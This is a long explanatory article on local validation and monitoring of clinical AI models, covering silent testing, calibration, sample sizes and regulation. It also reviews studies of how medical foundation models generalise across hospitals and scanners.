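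In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues propose testing a model before every local deployment and regularly afterwards. They are most doubtful about models whose inputs describe how a hospital delivers care. They write that if a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible.

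The argument is weaker for models that depend only on biology. Nigam Shah, one of the researchers behind the 2023 proposal, says in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022) that such models should work the same way for everyone. Futoma and colleagues also accept that broad use may be feasible in some areas of medical imaging, such as diagnosing diabetic eye disease.

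But medical images also contain information about the hospital, as the pneumonia study showed. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched patients by scanner and order priority, it dropped to 0.52, barely better than chance. An image model may therefore need local testing even if nobody gives it information about how the hospital works.

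### Testing before adoption

Youssef and colleagues suggest starting with historical data and then running the model in silent mode, where software records its predictions but clinicians do not act on them. A full procedure might have six steps:

1. Write down the task, the exact version of the model, how the hospital will confirm the right answer, and what results would be acceptable.
2. Run the model on stored records of recent local patients and choose a provisional threshold for raising an alert.
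3. Run it silently on new patients as they arrive.
4. Compare its predictions with what happened to those patients, checking both discrimination and calibration.
5. Recalibrate or fine-tune the model if necessary, then test the changed version on patients who played no part in the changes.
6. Switch on the alerts and begin monitoring.

Silent running can reveal faults that tests on stored records miss. For example, a stored record may contain a blood result that arrived two hours after the model would have had to make its prediction. Clinicians also don't see the predictions during silent running, so the predictions can't influence treatment and change the outcomes. Some hospitals may have no suitable records, and Youssef and colleagues cite a model of deterioration in COVID-19 that a team ran silently without historical data.

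To check calibration, the hospital can compare the predicted risk p̂ with the observed risk p on the log-odds scale:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b·log(p̂/(1 − p̂)).

Perfect calibration gives a = 0 and b = 1. If b is below 1, the predictions are too extreme. The COVID-19 model had a pooled slope of 0.50. With that slope and a = 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% would have a true risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% would have a true risk of 25%. The model would rank patients in the right order but exaggerate the differences between them.

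Clinicians set an alert threshold by weighing the harm of a missed case against that of a false alarm, so the threshold works as intended only if the model's risk estimates are well calibrated. If missing a case does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, an alert is worthwhile when the true risk exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A model that overestimated every risk by a factor of 2.7, as EuroSCORE did on average by 2011, would raise that alert at a true risk of 3.7%. The hospital also has to check that it has enough staff to respond, since most alerts for a rare disease may be false alarms.

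Youssef and colleagues want recurring local validation to replace external validation as the main standard. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* is more moderate, recommending local testing and silent running for a model that one institution will use and giving external validation more importance when the model is meant for use at many institutions. External validation is also useful before local testing begins. A hospital choosing among ten products cannot run all of them silently, but results from other sites can help it decide which one or two to try.

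### How many patients a local test needs

The main practical objection is that small hospitals do not have enough cases. Suppose a hospital expects a sensitivity of 90% and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of confirmed cases it needs is about

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138,

or roughly 140. At 2% prevalence, it would have to test about 7,000 patients to find that many cases. A hospital with 20,000 eligible patients a year would need about four months, and one with 1,000 would need seven years. By then the patients, the equipment and probably the model would have changed.

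Van Calster and colleagues cite a similar rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group, which means 5,000 to 10,000 patients at 2% prevalence. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a review of 78 external validation studies in which 46% fell short of this target, with fewer than 100 events. Checking groups of patients separately takes even more data, because each group needs its own 140 cases for the same precision.

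A hospital can reduce the burden by estimating sensitivity from past cases instead of waiting for new ones. It can search its archive for 140 patients with a confirmed diagnosis and run the model on their images or records. It can estimate specificity from a separate sample of patients without the disease. But an archive contains only the cases that doctors found, and a sample that overrepresents cases cannot show directly whether the predicted risks match the hospital's real rate of disease.

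A small test can also reveal a large error. A hospital with 1,000 patients a year and 2% prevalence expects 20 cases. If the model predicted 54, an overestimate as large as EuroSCORE's average in 2011, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. The hospital could then lower the predicted risks for all its patients, which takes far less data than retraining the model. Youssef and colleagues add that even small amounts of local data can be valuable for adapting a model.

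### Pooling and shared testing services

Several small hospitals could pool their results. Seven hospitals with 1,000 patients each would together find 140 cases in a year. The pooled score might still hide a failure at one of them, so each hospital also needs its own estimate. Statisticians often use a compromise called partial pooling, which moves a hospital's result towards the group average when its own data are sparse:

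estimate = w × local result + (1 − w) × group average, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of true performance across hospitals, and s is the standard error of the local result. Suppose the average sensitivity is 90%, τ is 5 points, and one hospital measures 80% in 20 cases, with a standard error of 6.7 points. Then w is about 0.36, and the estimate for that hospital is about 86%. This estimate is sensible if the hospital is much like the others. If it has an unusual scanner, partial pooling could hide a real problem, so the hospital should report the 80% as well.

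A regional laboratory or university could also run the tests for many hospitals, so that each would not need its own statisticians and software. Futoma and colleagues point out that one hospital can reuse another's methods for preparing data and testing models even when it cannot use the other's model. The Multicenter Perioperative Outcomes Group, a consortium of more than 60 US medical centres, already has much of the necessary organisation. Its members convert their surgical records to standard terms and send them to a central registry every month, and staff audit part of the data every quarter.

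A shared service still has to test the system each hospital uses. Testing on a registry of cleaned records can show whether a model's predictions are accurate, but it may miss a fault in one hospital's live data feed. Each hospital would still need a short period of silent running, which it could use mainly to check the model's connection to that feed.

### A transfusion model at 45 hospitals

The consortium's registry also supplied some of the best evidence that models can work at hospitals where they were not trained. *Multicenter Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Surgical Transfusion Risk* (Lou, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested a model called S-PATH on 3,275,956 operations at 45 US hospitals. S-PATH predicts whether a patient will need a red blood cell transfusion during surgery, so that staff can test the patient's blood beforehand. It uses gradient boosting, which combines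 many small decision trees, and is not a foundation model. Its 20 inputs include age, weight, blood results and the planned procedure's past transfusion rate.

That last input adapts the model to each hospital, because each hospital enters its own transfusion rate for the procedure. If 5 of 100 patients received blood during a procedure at hospital A, the input for that procedure there is 5%. The researchers calculated the rates from operations in 2016–2019 and tested the model on operations from 2020 and 2021, without retraining it at any hospital.

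They compared S-PATH with the usual practice of ordering blood tests according to the procedure's local transfusion rate alone.

| Median across 45 hospitals | S-PATH | Procedure rate alone |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.929 | 0.857 |
| Sensitivity | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| Patients recommended for a blood test | 32.5% | 51.6% |

S-PATH's AUC was above 0.91 at more than three quarters of the hospitals. With nearly the same sensitivity as usual practice, it recommended blood tests for fewer patients, by a median of 17.9 percentage points.

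These results show that one fixed model can rank patients well at many hospitals, but not how much the local transfusion rates contributed. Lou and colleagues suggest that the large, carefully checked training set and the small number of inputs may also have helped, and their comparison does not separate these effects. The study was also a simulation using past records. S-PATH's sensitivity was almost identical across hospitals, with the middle half between 95.8% and 96.0%, which suggests that the researchers set each hospital's threshold using the same outcomes they used to measure sensitivity. A hospital adopting the model would have to choose its threshold in advance and might miss the target sensitivity.

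S-PATH's performance varied more at hospitals with fewer operations, and Lou and colleagues could not explain why. Large academic centres were overrepresented in the study, and most of the community hospitals were in Michigan. Lou and colleagues conclude that hospitals, especially smaller ones, should still validate S-PATH locally before using it. The study also excluded operations for which the hospital had fewer than 50 earlier examples of the procedure (2.1% of the total), so even this portable model needed a record of each hospital's past operations.

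### Monitoring after adoption

A model that passes its local test can still get worse later. Hospitals can monitor four kinds of information, but the most useful kind often arrives last.

| What to monitor | When it is available | What a change may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Same day | A missing data field, a new scanner or a different mix of patients |
| Predictions | Same day | A sudden rise in the share of patients flagged |
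| Clinicians' responses | Days | Alerts that staff have begun to ignore |
| Confirmed outcomes | Weeks to years | A loss of sensitivity or calibration |

Data on inputs arrive before data on outcomes, so many monitoring systems check for input drift, a change in the distribution of what the model receives. But input drift does not always reduce performance. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of patients under 65 and 5% of older ones. If the share of older patients rises from 40% to 60%, the overall error rate falls from 8% to 7%, but an alarm based on age would still go off.

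A new scanner can change a foundation model's embeddings without changing the predictions made from them. If the scanner shifts every embedding by the same vector δ, a linear probe's score, w·φ(x) + b, changes by w·δ. When δ is perpendicular to w, that change is zero, so every prediction stays the same however large the shift is.

Performance can also fall with no visible drift in the inputs. If hospital A ended its antibiotic programme, a patient with the same recorded features might now have a different risk of infection. Futoma and colleagues say that A should then update its model. Staff who monitored only the inputs might miss the change, so someone also has to tell the people running the model when policy changes. Input alarms are a good reason to investigate, but hospitals need confirmed outcomes to measure performance.

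### Late, missing and altered outcomes

Some outcomes take a long time to confirm. If a model predicts cancer within a year, a hospital with 7,000 eligible patients a year needs one year to enroll enough patients to yield 140 cases and another to finish following the last of them. By the time the hospital has its first precise result, the model may have been in use for two years.

A hospital may never learn of some cases that its model misses. Suppose the model flags 126 of 140 patients who have a disease. If doctors order a confirmatory test only for flagged patients, and 4 of the 14 missed patients later return with symptoms, the hospital will count 130 cases and calculate a sensitivity of 97%, although the true figure is 90%. Testing a random sample of unflagged patients as well would give a less biased estimate.

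A successful model can also make its predictions look wrong. Suppose it correctly gives 100 patients a 20% risk of a serious complication, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. Only 10 patients have the complication instead of 20, so the model appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrates it to predict 10%, doctors may stop treating similar patients, and the complications will return. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention.

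One remedy is to record the treatments and compare the results with those from silent running, when the model could not influence care. But other parts of care may have improved since then. Introducing the model on different wards at different times gives a better comparison, because wards still waiting for it show what happens without it over the same period. *From bedside to bench* says that researchers must repeat external validation as populations and care change, though it accepts that validation after deployment brings its own challenges.

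### Rules for suspension and updates

Before switching on a model, a hospital should decide what would make it suspend the model, since staff may find it hard to give up a tool they have come to rely on. Some rules need no statistics. For example, the hospital can stop using the model at once if the data feed fails, a laboratory changes its units or the vendor installs an untested version. Staff also need to know how they will work without the model.

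Rules based on performance have to allow for chance. A hospital with 140 cases a year sees about 35 each quarter. If the true sensitivity is 90%, the measured figure will often be several points higher or lower, so one quarter's data can reliably reveal only a large fall. Frequent checks also raise more false alarms. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46%.

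A reasonable policy might therefore have two limits. Crossing the first would start an investigation, and crossing the second would suspend the model until it passed another silent test. The right limits depend on how much harm an error could do and what care patients would receive without the model.

Each updated version of a model needs its own test. Youssef and colleagues favour regular retraining and fine-tuning, but the more often a hospital updates its model, the less time it has to test each version. Recalibration changes less and is easier to check. It can correct predicted risks that are consistently too high or too low, but it cannot fix a model that no longer distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones.

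### What regulators require

Regulators in Europe and the United States place most duties on manufacturers. None of the rules described below requires a hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain them consistently throughout their life. Manufacturers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not set minimum levels for any medical task. Once the rules apply, Article 26 will require hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them, and to suspend use of any system they have reason to think presents a risk.

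These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the law delays the high-risk rules until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, and until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas the Act lists. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 15 and 26. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the amending law also revises the requirements for monitoring products on the market.

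Until then, manufacturers must follow the EU's existing medical device rules. These require them to provide clinical evidence before a device goes on sale, and afterwards to collect data on its performance and report serious incidents. Organisations called notified bodies, which national authorities designate to assess devices, check the evidence for most diagnostic software. Team-NB, which represents these bodies, says a single procedure will cover both the device rules and the AI Act.

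The division between the two laws may change again. The European Commission has proposed moving medical devices to another part of the AI Act. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission adopted a further act saying so. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the European Parliament's health committee also wants to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission write rules specifically for AI devices. Under its position, some updates would no longer trigger a full reassessment, which could help manufacturers correct a model whose performance had drifted.

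Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on its provider's duties. A hospital that follows the advice to fine-tune a model for its own patients might therefore have to meet requirements written for manufacturers. Whether a small recalibration counts as a substantial modification will matter a great deal to hospitals with few regulatory staff.

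The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has addressed this problem through predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer describes in advance which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. A plan can include changes that differ between sites, which would let a manufacturer recalibrate a model for each hospital within agreed limits.

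The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, which covers the whole life of an AI device, recommends that manufacturers report performance in relevant groups of patients and, where appropriate, describe how they will monitor the device in use. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices and detect drift. Neither document creates a binding duty, although manufacturers must report certain serious incidents under separate rules.

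US rules on health software are more directly useful to a hospital running its own test. Since January 2025, developers of certified health-record systems have had to give users information about the predictive tools they supply. This information covers the data used to develop each tool, its external validation and, where available, its performance on local data. In December 2025 the federal health department proposed removing these requirements. A hospital should check whether they still apply. If they do not, it can ask for the same information in its purchase contract.

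## Does broad pretraining make models consistent across hospitals and scanners?

Some researchers expect broad pretraining to make foundation models behave the same way everywhere, which could let hospitals do less local testing. *Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs*, a review, credits extensive pretraining for the performance of pathology models across scanners, institutions and stains. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* states the same expectation, on the grounds that the pretraining slides come from many centres, but notes that the evidence so far is mixed.

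Other researchers find that encoders record which hospital an image came from as well as the disease it shows. Self-supervised training doesn't indicate which differences between images matter medically. If the task is to match two altered copies of the same slide, the laboratory's stain is a useful clue, so the encoder may learn to represent it. More data of the same kind could make the encoder better at recognising hospitals as well as tumours.

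### Counting neighbours

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced a way to measure which of the two signals is stronger. Their robustness index looks at the k images whose embeddings are closest to each image's own. It divides the number of neighbours that share the image's biological class by the number that come from the same medical centre:

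R_k = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yᵢⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cᵢⱼ = cᵢ).

Here yᵢ and cᵢ are the class and centre of image i, yᵢⱼ and cᵢⱼ are those of its j-th nearest neighbour, and 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. De Jong and colleagues set k to 50.

Suppose a tile of breast cancer from hospital A has these ten nearest neighbours:

| | From hospital A | From another hospital |
|---|---|---|
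| Breast cancer | 4 | 2 |
| Another cancer | 3 | 1 |

Six of this tile's neighbours share its cancer type and seven share its hospital, so its index is 6/7, or 0.86. A later version of the index excludes neighbours that share both cancer type and hospital, or neither. It divides the 2 neighbours with the same cancer type but a different hospital by the 5 that share only one of the two, which gives 0.4. This version runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 corresponds to 1 on the original scale.

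De Jong and colleagues tested ten pathology encoders on 2,000 tiles covering five cancer types and five centres. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow both scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier could identify the centre from Phikon-v2's embeddings with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 83.0% for the cancer type.

An encoder can score about 1 on this index and still be useless for diagnosis. In this dataset, two tiles picked at random share a cancer type 21% of the time and a centre 21% of the time, so an encoder that arranged the tiles at random would score about 1, higher than nine of the ten real encoders. The index measures the balance between the cancer-type and centre signals, so it has to be read together with accuracy.

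The researchers also checked whether the hospital signal caused mistakes. They classified each tile by the most common label among its neighbours, then examined the neighbours that contributed to wrong predictions. If the hospital had no influence, about 20% of these neighbours would have come from the same hospital as the tile. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

### PathoROB

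PathoROB is a larger benchmark built on the same idea. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (2025; published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026), Kömen, de Jong and colleagues used it to test 20 pathology models on 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. All 20 had robustness deficits. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a separate benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that their scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 on the 0-to-1 scale.

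HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* reports that the source hospital could be predicted from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy. Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph-node tissue separated first by hospital, while Virchow2's separated first into tumour and normal tissue and then by hospital. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because it had associated the tile's hospital with healthy tissue.

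Kömen and colleagues also tried two ways of correcting the models after training. Stain normalisation recolours the images to a common standard, and batch correction adjusts the embeddings to remove differences between hospitals. These corrections considerably reduced the risk of diagnostic errors, but even together they did not eliminate the loss of performance across centres.

Models trained on more data tended to be more robust on PathoROB, with a rank correlation of 0.692, which gives some support to the case for broad pretraining. According to HealthCapital, the best performers were larger models trained on more diverse data, and models trained on images and text together. These properties often occur together, so a comparison of 20 finished models cannot show which of them matters. Aignostics researchers helped build PathoROB, and the company also uses it to demonstrate the robustness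 of its own model, Atlas 2, so results from other groups are particularly useful.

### Diagnoses at a new site

An encoder's features can identify the hospital without making diagnoses worse, so the predictions need a separate test. In *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts*, Gustafsson and Rantalainen (2024) used PANDA, a dataset of 10,616 prostate biopsies from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands and the Karolinska Institute in Sweden. They froze 11 pathology encoders and an ordinary image network, then trained classifiers on the features to grade each biopsy from 0 to 5. They measured agreement with the recorded grade using a weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

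The classifier built on UNI scored 0.888 when the training and test data both included slides from Radboud and Karolinska, but only 0.247 when it was trained on Radboud slides and tested on Karolinska slides. Scores also fell substantially for every other encoder.

The mix of grades differed between the sites, so the researchers tested whether this prevalence shift caused the performance drop. They first gave both sites equal numbers of each grade, and the drop shrank only slightly. They then used only Radboud slides and changed only the mix of grades between training and testing, which caused a small drop. They concluded that the appearance of the slides was the main problem. Neither test rules out that differences in how pathologists at the two sites assign grades also contributed.

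Training on more Radboud slides improved results at Radboud but not at Karolinska. Adding some Karolinska slides quickly brought performance at Karolinska close to that of training on Karolinska data alone. The encoders had evidently captured enough information to grade the Karolinska slides, but a classifier trained on Radboud slides could not use it.

How much a new site matters also depends on the task. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* (Akebli and Della Mea, 2026) compared ten frozen encoders on two datasets. The SemiCOL task is to tell bowel cancer from benign tissue, using 499 slides from four centres and three scanners. The BEETLE task is to sort breast tissue into four classes, using 583 usable slides from five centres and seven scanners. The researchers first mixed all sources in training and testing, then held out one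 centre or one scanner at a time.

| Change from the mixed test, in percentage points | New centre | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| SemiCOL, AUC | −0.7 to +0.2 | −1.0 to +0.1 |
| BEETLE, AUC | −3.8 to −1.6 | −3.7 to −1.7 |
| BEETLE, accuracy | −8.8 to −3.6 | −10.9 to −5.6 |
| BEETLE, F1 averaged over classes | −14.0 to −6.9 | −19.5 to −13.6 |

*Each range covers the ten encoders.*

A team that tested only on SemiCOL would have concluded that all ten encoders were robust. On BEETLE, the errors were concentrated in the clinically important distinction between cancer that has invaded the surrounding tissue and abnormal cells that have not. With Virchow2, the classifier called 2.8% of non-invasive tiles invasive in the mixed test, 8.2% at a new centre and 14.1% on a new scanner. With Phikon-v2, the corresponding figures were 3.9%, 24.4% and 30.4%.

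Akebli and Della Mea conclude that new scanners are harder than new centres. The F1 scores may exaggerate the difference, because one of the seven scanners had no images of invasive tissue. If the software gave invasive tissue an F1 of zero for that scanner, an average of about 0.85 would fall by 0.12, roughly the size of the extra loss they report for this class. Accuracy doesn't have this problem and also fell more on new scanners, so their conclusion probably holds, but with a smaller difference.

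### Near-perfect scores that do not transfer

The contrast between familiar and new data is even sharper for white blood cells. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, trained linear probes on 15 frozen encoders to identify five cell types in images from one source. On held-out images from that source, the average F1 across cell types was between 0.98 and 0.997. They then tested the probes, without retraining, on three public datasets that other groups produced with different equipment. They report that F1 fell by 34–72%, but the individual drops in their table range from about 29% to 75%.

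The encoders' ranking also changed. DinoBloom-L, an encoder made for blood cells, ranked first on familiar data but tenth on the MLL23 dataset, with a score of 0.552. RedDino, another blood-cell encoder, ranked first on MLL23 with 0.704, and DINOv2-B, pretrained on everyday images, ranked third with 0.650. Part of the reordering is unsurprising, because 11 of the 15 encoders scored within 0.01 of one another on the familiar data, and differences that small are weak evidence of which is better. DinoBloom-L also did somewhat better with the larger images it was designed for, but it still didn't rank first.

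DinoBloom's pretraining data included all three of the new datasets, so pretraining on a dataset's images did not guarantee good results on it. Sharma and Tapadiva could not measure how much it helped, because they trained the probes on the only dataset that was not in DinoBloom's pretraining data.

Confidence also became unreliable. The average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy rose from 0.4 percentage points on familiar data to 35 points on the new datasets. Recalibrating on familiar data reduced the gap only to 32 points, while recalibrating with labels from each new dataset reduced it to 7, which supports local calibration.

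### Pretraining on the right organ

If broad pretraining is not enough, a developer might try training the model further on the kind of image it will see. Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 encoders in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*. They trained linear probes to predict breast density, cancer status and the BI-RADS category, a radiologist's rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They trained the probes on three public datasets, one for each task, and tested them on 12 external public datasets.

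| Encoder | Pretraining | BI-RADS | Density | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Everyday images | 0.635 | 0.848 | 0.677 |
| DINOv3-EMBED | The same, then one US mammography dataset | 0.601 | 0.853 | 0.626 |
| RAD-DINO | Radiology images | 0.588 | 0.845 | 0.565 |
| MaMA | Mammograms with text | 0.646 | 0.865 | 0.718 |
| Mammo-FM | Mammograms with text | 0.688 | 0.846 | 0.714 |

*Scores are mean AUCs on external datasets.*

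The comparison between DINOv3 and DINOv3-EMBED is the most informative because the two encoders differ only in further training. That further training, on mammograms from one dataset, improved density prediction by 0.005 but reduced the other two scores by 0.034 and 0.051. The best encoders were trained on mammograms paired with text. But general medical encoders trained with text scored no better on average than encoders trained on everyday images, so text alone does not explain the advantage.

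The text may help most when it describes what the task requires. MaMA's developers generated its reports from recorded details such as breast density, and MaMA predicted density better than the other encoders. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the reports explain this result, but they did not test that explanation. They also found that embeddings from the best encoders still showed which dataset an image came from.

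Scores on familiar data predicted scores on external data better here than in the blood-cell study, with rank correlations of 0.89 for BI-RADS, 0.76 for density and 0.61 for cancer. The cancer results are harder to interpret because the datasets define cancer differently. Some use biopsy-like outcomes or curated annotations, and one derives the label from the BI-RADS category.

### When the institution predicts the answer

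Clinical text also carries marks of its source, because hospitals have their own abbreviations and templates. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, studied what happens when these marks help predict the label, as the hospital did in the pneumonia study. They trained classifiers to detect signs of drug abuse, using a dataset that combined notes on chronic pain patients at the University of Washington with discharge notes from intensive care patients elsewhere.

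They described the link between source and label with a ratio:

α = P(Y = 1 given source 2) / P(Y = 1 given source 1).

In the main experiment, α was 0.33 in the training data. For example, if each source supplied half the notes, 30% of source 1's notes and 10% of source 2's might be positive. The researchers then varied α in the test data while keeping the overall share of positive notes and the mix of sources constant. They plotted performance against the logarithm of α and fitted a line. A slope of zero would mean that changing α had no effect on performance.

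With 20% of notes positive, the slope's magnitude was 0.012 for features from Llama 2, a general language model, and 0.016 for a record of which words appeared in each note. It was 0.035 for Sentence-BERT, a smaller language model. Llama 2's broad pretraining therefore gave it only a slight advantage over the word record, and Sentence-BERT was more sensitive than either.

A statistical correction had a larger effect on Sentence-BERT. The researchers gave the classifier the source z as an extra input during training, then averaged its predictions over the sources:

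P(y given x) = Σ_z P(y given x, z) · P(z).

This reduced Sentence-BERT's slope from 0.035 to 0.005 but changed Llama 2's much less. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) likewise found that removing the correlation between source and label from the training data remains a strong baseline. Both remedies need a record of where each training note came from. They also address a different problem from the one in the prostate study, where performance fell even after the researchers balanced the grades at both sites.

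### Why features fail on a new dataset

In the prostate results, the Karolinska features contained the grade, but the Radboud classifier could not recover it. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (Luu and Tuchinov, 2026) investigated a similar failure in brain MRI, using 4,167 scans from 17 public datasets and eight frozen representations. These included representations from two foundation models pretrained on brain scans (BrainIAC and BrainFM) and two pretrained on scans of many organs (3DINO and SAM-Med3D).

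Their main task was to identify the MRI sequence, the scanner setting that determines which tissues look bright. They chose this task because it is easy. If a probe can identify the sequence within every dataset but not in a new one, missing information cannot explain the failure. They trained each probe on 16 datasets and tested it on the seventeenth.

| Encoder | Identifies the dataset | Sequence, familiar dataset | Sequence, new dataset | Direction consistency |
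|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedicalNet | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| BrainIAC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| BrainFM | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 3DINO | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

*The first three columns of scores are balanced accuracies. The scores for new datasets are averages over the ten datasets with more than one sequence.*

Luu and Tuchinov tested three explanations for the falls.

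The features encode the dataset, but this does not predict failure. 3DINO identified the dataset most accurately and also transferred best. A copy of its network with random weights identified the dataset least accurately (0.79) and transferred poorly (0.50). Even an untrained network of another design identified the dataset with 94% accuracy.

The researchers tried two ways of subtracting each dataset's average embedding, one of which used the new dataset's labels to allow for its mix of sequences. Neither significantly changed how well any representation transferred. Subtraction would have repaired the damage if a new scanner had moved all of a dataset's embeddings by the same amount, leaving the sequences in the same positions relative to one another.

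**The class directions differ between datasets.** Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions. In dataset A, scans from the T2 sequence lie to the right of scans from the T1 sequence, so a probe learns to separate them by horizontal position. In dataset B, the T2 scans lie directly above the T1 scans. The two groups are just as far apart, but they have the same horizontal position, so the probe does no better than chance. Shifting all of dataset B in any direction would not help.

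To measure this, the researchers calculated the average embedding μ of each sequence m in each dataset d, and subtracted the dataset's centre c:

o(d, m) = μ(d, m) − c(d).

The result, o(d, m), is the direction in which a sequence differs from the rest of its dataset. Direction consistency is the cosine of the angle between this direction in the new dataset and the average direction for the same sequence in the training datasets, averaged over sequences. The cosine is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are perpendicular, as in the example.

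Probes transferred better to datasets with more consistent directions (rank correlation 0.60). Some of this relation is built in, because the consistency measure uses the new dataset's labels. But a version calculated only from the training datasets also helped predict which representations would transfer (0.69 across 11 representations, including controls). Consistency alone is not sufficient. BrainIAC had consistent directions but transferred poorly, because the differences between its sequences were small compared with the variation within each one.

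### Why removing the dataset signal does not help

Luu and Tuchinov tested whether removing the dataset's identity from the features improves transfer, using four standard methods on all eight representations. None of the 32 combinations of method and representation significantly improved transfer, and seven made it significantly worse. One of the methods, LEACE, removes the information a linear classifier could use to identify the dataset while changing the features as little as possible. For the seven neural networks, it reduced the accuracy of identifying the dataset from 0.84–0.95 to 0.03–0.26, but did not significantly improve transfer.

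Because the directions disagree in the two-dimensional example, part of what distinguishes dataset A from dataset B is where each one's T2 scans lie. Removing the features that separate the datasets therefore also removes some information about the sequence. After LEACE, the accuracy of identifying the sequence within the training datasets fell by 0.14 to 0.24. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by only 0.01 to 0.05.

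Broader pretraining helped. 3DINO, pretrained on about 100,000 MRI, CT and PET scans, and SAM-Med3D, pretrained on about 22,000 CT and MRI scans, both transferred better than an untrained network on all ten datasets with several sequences. The two models pretrained only on brain scans did not do significantly better than the untrained network. Luu and Tuchinov suggest that varied pretraining forces a model to represent contrast in the same way across scanners.

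Some of the advantage came from preprocessing. With a different method of scaling image brightness, 3DINO's score fell from 0.72 to 0.62 and MedicalNet's rose from 0.44 to 0.60. MedicalNet had also been pretrained on MRI and CT, so exposure to more than one kind of scan does not reliably produce consistent directions. The study included only two broad and two brain-specific foundation models, so it cannot separate the effect of varied pretraining data from the effects of other differences between the models.

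The result was also weaker for a subtler property, the patient's sex. Every representation scored between 0.51 and 0.69 (chance is 0.50) when predicting it on new datasets, and 3DINO had no clear advantage. Displacement explained part of this failure, since centring each dataset raised the score of a set of simple image statistics from 0.51 to 0.61.

Displacement also mattered in the blood-cell study, where the largest measurable effect was a change in the average features. Sharma and Tapadiva corrected it with averages that gave each predicted cell type equal weight, which raised F1 by 0.059 on average. A simpler correction, using the average of all cells, reduced F1 by 0.07 when the mix of cells resembled real blood samples, because the most common type dominated the average. A correction that works in one field can fail in another. Before choosing one, a team should check whether its features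 have shifted or its class directions differ between data sources.

### What scale, diversity and training method explain

The evidence that scale alone makes models more robust is weak. PathoROB found a correlation between training data and robustness, but newer pathology encoders pretrained on at least twice as many slides as their predecessors showed only small and inconsistent gains in transfer from Radboud to Karolinska. Akebli and Della Mea found no clear relation between robustness and parameter count. SAM-Med3D transferred almost as well as 3DINO with less than a quarter as many pretraining scans.

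One reason may be that a larger collection is not always more varied. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that most leading pathology models were trained on slides from one institution or a few health systems. A million slides from one laboratory include many examples of disease but little of the variation between laboratories. The brain-MRI results and the limited benefit of further training on one mammography dataset both fit this explanation, though neither study varied only the number of hospitals.

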